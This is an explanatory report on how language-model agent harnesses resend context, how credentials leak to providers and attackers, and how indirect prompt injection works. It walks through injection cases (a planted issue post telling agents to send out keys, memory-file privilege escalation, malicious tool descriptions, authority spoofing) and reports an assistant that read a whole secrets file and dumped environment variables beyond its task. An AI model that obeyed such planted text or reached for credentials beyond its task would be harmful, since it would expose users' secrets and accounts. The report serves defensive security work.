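# Limiting what a language-model agent sees to protect credentials and resist prompt injection

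## What does a language-model agent see at each step?

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools, such as a command line, web browser, file reader or email account, and act on their results. People use agents to write software, search their email and complete tasks on websites. During this work, an agent comes across two kinds of text that need careful handling. The first is credentials, also called secrets, which are passwords, API keys (which let one program use another's services) and other values that grant access to whoever holds them. The second is text written by strangers, some of whom may want the agent to do things its user never asked for.

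Most agents pass all the text they collect to the model and resend it until the task ends. An agent could instead send only what the current step requires. Whether this protects credentials and weakens attacks, and how much it reduces accuracy, depends first on how text reaches the model.

### The agent loop

An ordinary program called the harness surrounds the model. It builds the model's input, runs the tools and stores the state of the task, while the model only turns text into more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first collects the model's input text. Software then converts this text into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. (These are different from the access tokens that some services issue as credentials.) The model produces output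 tokens from the input tokens, and the software converts them back into text. If the output is a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text it sent before and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The first request to the model contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the folders the agent may write to, the working directory, and the user's message. The model replies with a command that prints the README. The second request contains everything in the first, plus a record of the model's reasoning, the command, and the command's output. If the README had contained a password, the second request would have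 contained it too, because the harness automatically appends tool output.

The text in a request is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text in tokens, including the model's output. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, everything in the request counts toward the limit: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message, tool results, images, documents and tool definitions. Windows have grown large, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list one of a million tokens, enough for several novels, for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls to answer one message, so even a large window can fill up, and Codex then replaces the history with a shorter substitute (compaction). Until the window fills up, a harness doesn't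 need to leave anything out to stay within the limit.

### No memory between requests

The model keeps no record of the session. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot assemble the context from scratch on every call, and that nothing persists on the model's side between calls. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers send the full history each time and can include earlier replies that they wrote themselves. The model has no memory to check those replies against.

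Both companies can now store the conversation on their servers. OpenAI lets a developer pass the identifier of an earlier response, and Anthropic's message threads, introduced in beta on 2 November 2026, let a developer send only the new messages in each later request. This reduces the data sent over the network, but the model still has to process the history, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. Bolin explains that Codex avoids the OpenAI feature mainly to keep every request self-contained and to serve customers who have chosen to have OpenAI retain none of their data.

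A file that the agent printed at step 3 is in request 20 because the harness put it there again. If the harness leaves it out, the model can see only the parts that its own later replies repeated. Choosing and ordering this text is called context assembly. Most harnesses append to the earlier text because of cost and convenience, but the model does not require this. Mason built a system that sits between an unmodified client and the provider and replaces old file contents with one-line notes. The model requests a file again when it needs it.

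Providers reuse earlier computation only where the beginning of a new request exactly matches an old one, so a harness that changes something near the start makes them process everything after it again. Some models also restrict such edits more strictly. Anthropic warns that a harness gets an error if it edits an earlier message and then sends back Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning from a later turn. Anthropic also documents a setting for this check that makes the API drop the affected reasoning and accept the request, but the model then continues without that reasoning.

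### Indirect prompt injection

A model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens. Harnesses label the parts, and Codex ranks them by priority, with the system's text above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. Models learn to respect these labels in training, but training doesn't guarantee that they always will. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with operating systems, which can make a region of memory writable or executable but never both, so that data an attacker plants there cannot run as code. Language models have no equivalent barrier. An agent that reads an attacker's instructions in a web page, an email or a calendar event may follow them as if its user had given them. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the model through content the agent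 reads, rather than by sending it a request.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a real separation of instructions from data would stop a large share of prompt injections, but probably not all of them. Training the model to ignore any instruction that arrives as data is too strict for a useful agent, which has to learn how to use a tool from its documentation and may have good reason to follow a link from one page to the next. Softer versions, in which the model ranks sources by trust and follows the higher-ranked one in a conflict, don't guarantee protection, and attackers have got around them. Even a model that obeys no planted instruction still has to use the planted text in its work, and misleading examples in a tool's description can bias the arguments it puts into a call, so it still matters which strangers' text gets into a request.

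### Three harms

A context that mixes credentials with strangers' text can do damage in three ways, and they differ in whom one has to distrust.

The plainest risk is disclosure to the provider. A credential in a request goes to the company that runs the model and ends up in its logs. The provider, a member of its staff, or an intruder who gets into its records weeks later could then misuse the credential, even if no attacker took part in the session. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but a developer can switch this off. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and permits exceptions only by express authorisation, so most customers of that model cannot opt out.

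The provider rarely holds the only copy of a credential that has entered the context. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list the other places where it can end up: conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. They cite Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, as evidence that such stores attract intruders. In June 2024 it disclosed unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored with it. Those secrets were in a store built for them, not in a model's logs, and the disclosure does not establish that every secret got out. The incident supports the more modest claim that companies holding many people's credentials have to plan for a break-in.

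Exfiltration is the escape of a credential through what the model writes, either in its answer or in the arguments of a tool call. The provider may be honest in this case. The attacker is whoever receives the output, and usually also wrote some of the text that the agent read. Christodorescu and colleagues collect attacks on commercial products in which planted text led an agent to look up secrets and send them with a network command or inside a web address. A web address can carry a secret because a server receives the full address of every page requested from it. If the model writes an address on the attacker's server that ends in the credential, fetching the page sends the credential to the attacker.

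In October 2026, Anthropic closed part of this route by restricting the web-fetching tool in its managed agents. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session, for instance in a user's message, a search result or a page it fetched earlier. Anthropic states that an address found only in Claude's own output does not qualify. The restriction applies only to this tool, so a shell command can still send data out. Exfiltration can also be accidental, and Kenney and colleagues count ordinary model error among its triggers. For example, the model might copy a key into code that the user then publishes.

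The third harm, misuse of access, needs no credential in the context. An agent may have tools that send mail, merge code or delete files, and these tools can log in by themselves. The harm occurs when the agent follows injected instructions to use them. The user, the harness and the provider can all be honest, and the attacker who wrote the instructions needs no channel for getting anything back. Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy, Hardy's term for a program with legitimate authority that someone without authority tricks into using it. Kenney and colleagues conclude that keeping reusable credentials out of the context also keeps them out of most of the places that would have copied them, but that an agent holding no secret can still carry out an authorised and destructive operation.

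### Least privilege, applied to text

Security engineers apply the principle of least privilege to programs they do not fully trust. The principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is to grant a program only the permissions it needs to function, usually denying anything the policy does not list. Android, for example, lets each app read and write its own part of the file system but not any other app's.

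Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a typical agent can call any of its tools at any time, whether or not the task needs them. They trace this to a difficulty that ordinary software doesn't have. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can write down its permissions in advance, but an agent's purpose depends on the user's request and may change with the next one. An agent asked to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site for hosting code, only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything on the site.

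The same rule applies to data: the model should get only what it needs for the current step. Permission to use a piece of data is a poor guide to whether the model should see it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a coding agent that needs an API key to upload a packaged program to a server. An access check would correctly approve this use. Least privilege also requires that the key go only to that server, but if the key stays in the model's context for the rest of the session, the model can include it in any other tool call.

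Because the model keeps nothing between requests, a harness can apply the rule afresh each time and drop the key as soon as the upload is done. However, leaving the key out of request 21 does not remove it from the provider's log of request 20. The harness also has to judge what a step needs before the model has replied, and so before anyone knows what the model will ask for. If a model makes that judgment with strangers' text in view, an attacker can influence the result. Christodorescu and colleagues note, in discussing access policies, that clearing the context before each such judgment would be secure but would lose what the agent had learned.

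### A session of 40 requests

Suppose a coding agent makes 40 requests during one task, and its harness appends everything to the next request and removes nothing. The model replies to request 3 with a tool call that reads a settings file containing four credentials, only one of which the task needs. The harness runs the call after receiving that reply, so the credentials first appear in request 4. The model's reply to request 10 opens a public issue page where anyone can post, and someone has posted instructions telling agents to collect any keys in the project and send them to an outside address. Requests 11 through 40 therefore contain both those instructions and all four credentials.

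Request 4 completes the disclosure to the provider, including three unneeded credentials, before any attacker is involved. The attacker can first attempt exfiltration through the reply to request 11. The attacker can also first misuse the agent's tools through that reply, and could do so even if the agent had never opened the settings file.

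## Why does accumulated state end up in the model's context?

The four credentials in the 40-request session stayed in the context from request 4 to the end because the harness resent all the earlier content with each request and added the new content to it. Harnesses also begin each session with text that the user never typed, which they collect from files, tools and settings on the user's machine.

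### The append rule

Let Cₖ be the context of request k, rₖ and aₖ the reasoning and the action (usually a tool call) in the model's reply, and oₖ the tool's output. The next context is then

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ + rₖ + aₖ + oₖ

where the plus sign means "followed by". Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, studied how 12 agent harnesses assemble context and give a similar formula. They note that a harness may add all of the model's reply and the tool output or only part of them. In the default case it adds everything, and the formula has no term that takes anything away.

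Each context therefore contains all the earlier ones. If a piece of text first appears in request j of a session with n requests, the harness sends it n − j + 1 times, so the provider received the four credentials 37 times. The total amount of text sent also grows faster than the number of requests. If the first request has c tokens and each step adds d more, n requests contain nc + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. With 10,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more at each step, 40 requests contain about 2 million tokens and 80 requests contain about 7 million.

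The rule also keeps repeated content. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, both versions stay in the context, along with any password that appears in both.

### Context sources

The first context, C₁, already contains a lot of text. Li and colleagues use the term "context source" for each place from which a harness takes text, and they describe a source by its content, role and scope, and by when the harness loads it.

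The role is the text's priority label. OpenAI's models have five roles, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) and tool output. Anthropic's and Google's models have four, in a similar order. A source's scope can be everything the user does on one machine, one project, or one session. Some sources load when the agent starts and others only while it is working.

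Developers write instruction files to tell an agent about a project's rules. Each harness looks for its own file name, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or GEMINI.md for Google's Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues class these as memory files because the harness loads them into every new session. A file in the user's home folder applies to all projects, while one in a project folder usually loads only when the agent starts there. If a developer writes a password into such a file, the model provider receives it with the first request of every session, whatever the task. For *The New .env*, the security company Radware searched public projects on GitHub and found hundreds with a live password or access key in an instruction file, including working keys to AI services and to databases holding real data. The search covered only public projects, so it can't show how common the practice is in private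 ones.

Tool definitions give each tool's name, purpose and arguments, and they normally go out with every request whether or not the agent uses the tool. Many come from outside developers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to external tools, so they can put text written by strangers into the context. They seldom need to contain credentials. A tool's credentials often sit in a configuration file, which the harness can read without showing it to the model. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, found 24,008 different secrets exposed in MCP configuration files. Those secrets had leaked into published files, and they would typically enter an agent's context only if the agent opened such a file or printed its contents.

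Skills are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular job. The harness first loads only a skill's name and short description, then adds the full instructions when the agent decides to use it. Some harnesses also add information about the agent's surroundings, such as the project's folder tree or recent commit messages from Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. Outside contributors can name folders and write commit messages, so even this routine information can include untrusted text.

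Li and colleagues found that harnesses differ in which sources they load, when they load them and which roles they assign. Vendors often don't document this logic, so a user who wants to know what the model sees may have to read the harness's code or intercept its requests.

### How text gains authority

A harness assigns text a role based on where it loads the text from, which may not be where the text originated. Li and colleagues exploit this mismatch in attacks they call context privilege escalation.

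Suppose an agent opens a web page that tells it to record a new "project convention" in its memory file. The page enters the context as tool output, at the lowest priority. If the model obeys, the harness will load the convention from the memory file in the next session, where it may have the priority of a user's or developer's instruction. It can also affect every later session in the project, or even every project on the machine, whereas ordinary tool output disappears from the context when the session ends.

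Li and colleagues built a tool to look for such paths. It uses a language model to help find a harness's context sources, runs the harness to confirm each source's role, and then tries attacks. They report 282 vulnerable sources across the 12 harnesses, which included Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and they carried out at least one complete attack against every harness. The effects ranged from altered answers to running the attacker's code on the user's machine. The number of vulnerable sources does not measure how likely an attack is to succeed. The makers of Codex and Gemini CLI have since released versions meant to reduce the problem.

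For a harness that tries to send less, the copying matters more than the count, because removing the web page from later requests does not remove a sentence that the agent has already saved to its memory file. Li and colleagues are discussing with vendors whether harnesses could load fewer sources and filter out instructions that try to escalate.

### Why developers keep everything

A developer can append everything to the context with a line or two of code and without deciding what matters, whereas removing text requires a policy that may discard something the agent needs. Keeping an unneeded file wastes some tokens, but if the harness drops an error log that explains an earlier decision, the agent may repeat the work or undo it.

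Some text is also hard to recover. Mason distinguishes file contents, which an agent can usually reread from the same place, from command output and search results, which have no fixed address. Rerunning a failed test after the agent has changed the code, for example, may not reproduce the failure. A cautious developer who can't predict which details the agent will need has good reason to keep them all.

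Prompt caching adds a financial reason to keep accumulated state in the context. When the beginning of a request is unchanged, the provider reuses its earlier computation for that part. Under the append rule, only the end changes, so nearly all of each request matches the one before. In the sessions that Mason measured, 93.5% of input tokens came from the cache.

Caching also discourages editing old context far more than it discourages filtering new material. If a harness deletes a credential 20,000 tokens into a 100,000-token context, the provider can reuse its work on the first 20,000 tokens but has to process roughly 80,000 again. This happens only once, because later requests can reuse the edited version. Removing the credential from the tool output *before* appending it avoids the reprocessing, since the provider has not yet processed that text.

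Mason points out that cached tokens still take up room in the context window and that the model still has to attend to them for every token it writes. Caching also doesn't change what the model sees, so a credential in the cached part of a request is as available to the model as one that has just arrived.

### How much of the context is waste?

Mason measured the result in 857 sessions with 54,170 calls to a model. Together they carried 4.45 billion input tokens, which works out at about 63 calls per session and 82,000 tokens per call. Mason classed 21.8% of the tokens as structural waste:

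| Kind of waste | Share of input tokens |
|---|---|
| Definitions of tools that went unused | 11.0% |
| Old tool results that were no longer useful | 8.7% |
| Duplicated content | 2.2% |

(The parts add up to 21.9% because of rounding.) Unused tool definitions took up about 9,000 tokens on the average call. Each old tool result used many tokens in total because it was resent with request after request, and Mason puts the median amplification at 84.4 times.

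Mason describes these as production sessions, so they reflect actual use and not a fixed set of benchmark tasks. They are still one collection, and the waste in another could be quite different. Tool definitions, the largest source of waste, depend heavily on how many tools a user has connected, so someone with five tools will waste much less on them than someone with a hundred.

The 21.8% is also a poor estimate of how much *risky* text a harness could remove. Tool definitions make up half of it and seldom contain credentials, although an attacker may have written one. Old tool results are more worrying because they can include the contents of settings files. A password that the agent still needs would not count as waste, so a harness could remove a fifth of its tokens and still leave its most sensitive text in the context.

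### Printed output and error messages

Many credentials enter the context because a program printed them. Programmers often print a variable to check that it loaded correctly, and the value normally appears in the terminal of whoever ran the program. When an agent runs the same program, the harness captures the printed text and appends it as oₖ. The programmer may not have considered that this would send a key to a model provider.

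Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often agent skills do this and leak credentials in other ways. Skills are a good place to look because many run directly on the user's machine, where they can read settings files and environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to programs, often including keys). The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a snapshot of 170,226 taken on 12 February 2026 from SkillsMP, a public marketplace.

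The researchers first searched the sample for words and patterns associated with credentials, and dropped the 8,343 skills that contained none. They then analyzed the descriptions and code of the rest more closely, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran these in isolated sandboxes with fake credentials, under normal and hostile conditions, and watched where the credentials went. That left 1,427 skills, which three reviewers sorted by hand. The reviewers confirmed that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, were affected. Of these, 437 were carelessly written and 83 malicious.

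The 520 skills contained 1,708 issues. Chen and colleagues class 1,371 of them as vulnerabilities, and in 1,007 of those (73.5%), the skill printed or logged a credential. They attribute this to agent frameworks feeding printed output into the context, where anyone able to question the agent could ask for the credential in plain language. Of the leaks the researchers could exploit, 92.5% occurred in routine use without special privileges.

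The percentage counts issues rather than skills, so a skill with a dozen careless print statements is counted a dozen times. The sandbox tests used fake credentials, so the percentage also describes what would happen to a user's real ones. The 3.1% may be too low, because the first search could have missed credentials with unfamiliar names and the code analysis supported only Python and JavaScript. Even so, a few attackers probably don't account for the main result, since ordinary debugging habits caused most of the vulnerabilities.

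Error messages reach the model by the same route. A program that can't connect to a database may print the address it tried, which can include the username and password. The agent needs the message to work out what went wrong, so it has a reason to keep it in its context.

### One token, ten sessions

An agent can also read far more than it needs without any fault in the program it runs. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that NordLayer, a network-security company, found with its AI Scout monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer had asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file that also contained production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

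The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service. When it then came across a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. The assistant later acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

This admission could not protect the next session because, as NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika observes, agents don't retain rules between sessions. The project's instructions, however, would remain and would lead a new session to the same file. A company could prevent this by changing the instructions or moving the token. Even extracting only the line with the GitLab token would have kept the other credentials out of the context, although the model would still have seen the token.

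TechRadar's account shows that an agent can repeatedly send the same unneeded credentials to a provider with no attacker involved. It doesn't mention anyone misusing the passwords. One incident cannot show how common such cases are, and NordLayer has an interest in publicising them.

### Commands saved with their secrets

Credentials in the context can end up in files that outlast the session. Claude Code asks for permission before running most shell commands, and the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that the harness then writes the exact command to a settings file in the project folder. In *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, Cornelißen (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a quick look at a test database. Claude proposes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration,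 and when the user approves it permanently, the password is saved in the settings file too.

Apiiro, another security company, searched public GitHub projects for these files in November 2026. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, it found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one real secret. Those 1,122 copies contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud service. Including older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved chat transcripts raises the total to 2,539. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

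The secrets appear to build up with use. Cornelißen reports that one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two Claude models, which suggests that the harness causes it. It also examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code stored the full command in this way by default.

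Lakera had found the same problem in April 2026 in npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages included the settings file, and 33 of those files contained live credentials. That is about one file in 13, a much higher rate than Apiiro's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because one covers published packages and the other covers public GitHub projects.

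Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the harness sets Git to ignore the file when it creates it, so people must have created and published the exposed copies by hand. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that the harness puts this rule in the developer's personal Git settings, so the rule isn't copied with the project to another machine. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that in 539 of 1,105 affected projects, Claude was listed as a co-author of the commit that changed the file. Co-authorship doesn't prove that the agent chose to include the file, but it makes it hard to blame only people working alone. Cherny said that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent this, including basic secret scanning, but existing scanners miss many passwords inside commands.

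Saved secrets can also return to the model's context. A harness can check its permission rules without showing them to the model, but the settings file that holds them is in the project folder, and an agent that opens it will add every password saved there to the context. Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files and in the handoff notes agents leave for later work. A harness loads memory files automatically, so a password in one of them can be in the first request of the next session, before the agent has opened anything.

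## How does a crowded context make leaks and injected instructions more dangerous?

In the 40-request session, the four credentials and the attacker's instructions were in the context together for 30 requests, from 11 to 40. Sending the credentials in any request discloses them to the provider, whether or not the instructions are present. Theft by the attacker depends much more on both being in the context together. A harness can remove this overlap, but the provider will still have received the credentials.

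### Counting the exposure

If the credentials first appear in request i, the injected text first appears in request j, and the harness removes nothing before request n, both appear in n − max(i, j) + 1 requests. If the agent had read the issue page first and the settings file second, both would still have appeared in 30 requests. That order would have helped the attacker more, though, because the injection could have influenced whether the agent opened the settings file.

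Suppose the harness instead drops a piece of tool output after the first request that contains it:

| Dropped after one request | Requests with the credentials | Requests with the injected text | Requests with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 | 30 | 30 |
| The settings file | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| The issue page | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Dropping the settings file is enough to remove the overlap. But the credentials still go out at least once in every row, and that first transmission gives them to the provider and to anyone who can copy its logs. The other 36 transmissions expose them to no one new unless requests pass through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several companies hosting the model. A later request may then reach a company that received none of the earlier ones.

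The table is also correct only if the model never repeats a credential. If the agent logs in to a database by writing the password into a command, that command is part of the model's reply and stays in the history after the file is removed. A harness that tracks only tool output would miss this copy.

### Why sharing a context helps a thief

A model can't leak a password it has never seen. If the context contains injected instructions but no credentials, the agent has to find and open the settings file before it can send any credentials. This takes at least one more tool call, which the harness could block or refer to the user. If the credentials are already in the context, a single call can send them, and the attacker doesn't need to know where the project keeps its keys.

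The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. One such system was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. The security group Aim Labs found an attack on it, called EchoLeak, that could send private data out inside a web address. A fix is now in place.

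Willison's test covers everything a system can reach, including data outside the current request. An agent that can reopen the settings file still has access to private data after the harness drops the file from its context. The attacker must then get the agent to make one more tool call, which is a modest protection if the harness approves file reads automatically. Dropping a credential protects it more when the agent cannot fetch it again, as with a password that the user typed into the chat.

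Rich Harang of Nvidia gave developers a stricter rule at a 2025 security conference. He told them to assume that "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it," according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). He added that a context stays untrusted once hostile text has entered it, because the model will take in and reuse the malicious data. On this view, the attacker can use all four credentials from request 11 onward. Dropping the issue page before request 12 would not restore trust, since the model's reply to request 11 might already contain a plan that follows the attacker's instructions.

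Developers can also try to stop data from leaving, as Anthropic did when it limited which addresses its web-fetching tool may open. Such limits can have gaps, and Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul found one in a similar restriction in Anthropic's Claude chat assistant, which can draw on memories of a user's past conversations. A harness that also keeps credentials separate from untrusted text still has some protection if such a restriction fails.

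### Does an injection gain from staying in the context?

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, argue that an injection becomes more dangerous the longer it stays. Under the append rule, the model processes the attacker's text again before every later decision, so the attacker gets many attempts from one planted message. If each request gave the attack the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in m requests would be

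1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If p is 2% and each request is an independent attempt, an injection that appears in one request would succeed 2% of the time, and one that stays for 30 requests would succeed about 45% of the time. The attempts are probably not independent, because the same model reads the same words each time. If it ignored them at request 11, it may well ignore them at request 12.

Wen and colleagues looked for the effect in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work, and plants injections in what they read. They grouped runs by length and by the round, meaning a tool call and its output, in which the injection first appeared. The agent had no defence. The attack success rates were:

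| Length of run | Injection in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 steps | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
| 4 steps | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

The paper doesn't name the model in its table. Its main AgentDojo experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Without a defence, attacks on that model succeeded 30.66% of the time overall. Newer models may respond quite differently.

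In every row, earlier injections succeed more often, as the persistence argument predicts. But repeated chances can't account for the sizes of the differences. In a four-step run, one tool call remains after an injection in round 3, and three remain after an injection in round 1. If each call carried the 5.88% chance of success measured for round 3, injections in round 1 would succeed about 17% of the time, far below the measured 60.53%. Even among injections with one call left, success rates range from 5.88% in four-step runs to 35.00% in three-step runs.

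One possible explanation is that early and late injections occurred in different tasks. A task that starts with an untrusted message may be easier to hijack than one that reaches such a message after three routine steps, even if the harness deletes the message right afterward. Some of the groups may also be small. The table doesn't include counts, but 5.88% is consistent with one success in 17 runs, and 15.38% with two in 13.

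A successful attack can also change the length of the run. Suppose a task normally takes two tool calls, and the first returns an injection. If the model ignores it, the run counts as a failed attack on a two-step run. If the model obeys and makes two extra calls for the attacker, the run may count as a successful attack on a four-step run. Successes would then move into the longer rows while failures stayed in the shorter ones, so the success rate for round 1 would rise with length even if persistence had no effect. This way of counting would also explain why every row ends in zero, because an attack that succeeded after the last tool output would normally need another call, and that output would no longer be the last.

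The results are therefore consistent with an effect of persistence but don't isolate it. A better test would use the same task and injection throughout, and delete the injected text after one request in half of the runs. Any difference in how often the injection succeeds would come from the later requests. Wen and colleagues also built a system that keeps raw tool output out of the main agent's context, but it changes several things at once, so its success doesn't show how much the repetition matters.

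### Injections in long documents

An injection that stays in the context also has more and more text around it. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models and their defences handle injections worse in long inputs. Its four tasks are reviewing a research paper, screening a job applicant's résumé, reviewing a change to a program, and summarising an email thread. Each task has 100 documents that GPT-5 generated section by section, plus a set of real documents, with lengths from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Each injected instruction was for something a cheat might actually want, such as a high rating for the paper or approval of the code.

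The most successful of their six handwritten attacks was authority spoofing, which disguises the planted text as a message from someone the model might defer to. In the paper-review task, for example, the attacker writes that the conference organisers have already decided to accept the paper. Averaged over the four tasks, this attack succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Without an attack, the two models gave the answer the attacker wanted 8% and 10% of the time.

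Liu and colleagues then compared defences on their long documents with the same defences on three older benchmarks, whose inputs typically run from tens to a few hundred tokens. MetaSecAlign 8B is a small model that its developers trained to ignore instructions in data, and PromptLocate tries to find the injected text and delete it. The attack success rates were:

| Benchmark | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
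|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 61% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| LongPIBench | 98% | 45% | 78% |

A developer who had tested either defence only on short inputs would have thought the problem nearly solved. But the benchmarks differ in their tasks and their attackers' goals as well as in length. The attack may differ too. Liu and colleagues write that they used the same attack on every benchmark, a combination of several older tricks, but their LongPIBench figures match the averages of their results for authority spoofing, a stronger attack.

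They also ran controlled tests that added harmless text to the context, which give better evidence about length. They conclude that the added text has an effect of its own but don't know how it works. A defence may pick up a weaker signal when the injection is a smaller fraction of the input, or the injection's position relative to the trusted instructions may change how strongly each affects the model.

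The wording of an attack can matter more than the length of the document, and a long input doesn't make every injection work. On the email threads, the five older handwritten attacks succeeded against GPT-4o at most 3% of the time, while authority spoofing succeeded 69% of the time on threads from the same set.

Injections also succeeded more often in the middle or at the end of a document than at the front, especially in email threads and code reviews. In an agent's context, an early injection gets further from the end with every step. If the same pattern holds there, an old injection would lose influence as the context grows, which would offset some of the advantage it gains from repetition. LongPIBench doesn't test this, because each test is a single model call with one document and no tools.

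Detectors, which try to flag contaminated input before the model acts on it, also struggled with the long documents. One detector, DataSentinel, caught every attack on the paper reviews but also flagged every clean paper. Another, PIShield, raised no false alarms on the email threads but missed 85% of the attacks. Liu and colleagues tested the defences mainly with one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the exact rates may not apply to the large models behind most commercial agents. But those agents do work with long inputs, as Mason's coding sessions showed.

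### What a malicious tool can take

A tool that the user installs can also steal from a crowded context, even if it can't open any files. Normally, a tool receives only the arguments that the model writes for it. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tool's name and description can lead an agent to pass along much more than the job requires. The tool's code then forwards whatever it receives to the attacker. In experiments, the attack extracted users' prompts, conversation history and lists of installed tools. It remained effective when the victims' contexts differed substantially from those used to develop it, and when the agent ran on a different model.

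The attack gets around file permissions and encryption because the information leaves through the model's output. In the 40-request session, a password on the settings file would not protect the credentials from such a tool once the agent had read them. Jia and colleagues extracted prompts, history and tool lists rather than credentials from files, so their results don't include a success rate for file credentials. But a file's contents are in the same context, and the model can write them into a tool argument as easily as it can write a line of conversation.

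A malicious tool's description would also stay in context longer than the issue page. It would go out with the other tool definitions in all 40 requests, 37 of which would contain the credentials, and evicting old tool output would not remove it.

Jia and colleagues tested two kinds of defence and judged both insufficient. Models trained to resist manipulation when choosing a tool often became worse at choosing legitimate ones. Detectors that look for malicious names and descriptions usually rely on explicit commands or suspicious wording, which the attack doesn't need.

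### Two million prompts with fake secrets

The provider's copy of the credentials from request 4 is a separate risk. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026) investigated what happens to such copies. Between July and November 2026, his team at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services and watched for anyone who used them.

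Security engineers call such a secret a canary. It may be a key to a cloud account, a password or a web address, and nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, explains that Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider. If someone used a secret, he knew which request had leaked.

The most serious leaks came from break-ins at companies that host models. Moore found signs of intruders at three or more of them, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that none of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest break-in was in mid-July. In the largest case, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the intruders stole a couple of hundred keys to accounts with Amazon's cloud service. They tested some within hours and later used the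 stolen keys to send Amazon tens of thousands of requests. UA.News adds that they looked for stored files and more secrets, and created their own users to keep their access.

The provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before they reached a model, and Moore infers that the intruders were copying data as it entered the provider's systems. If he is right, a request can leak a credential even when the provider rejects it.

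Other leaks needed no break-in, because several companies that resell model access through online marketplaces could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features. Moore traced these leaks by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and seeing which secrets people later used. He also found that some hosting companies in the United States had passed prompts to AI organisations in China. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) reports that someone in China opened one of the planted links 24 days after Moore's team sent it.

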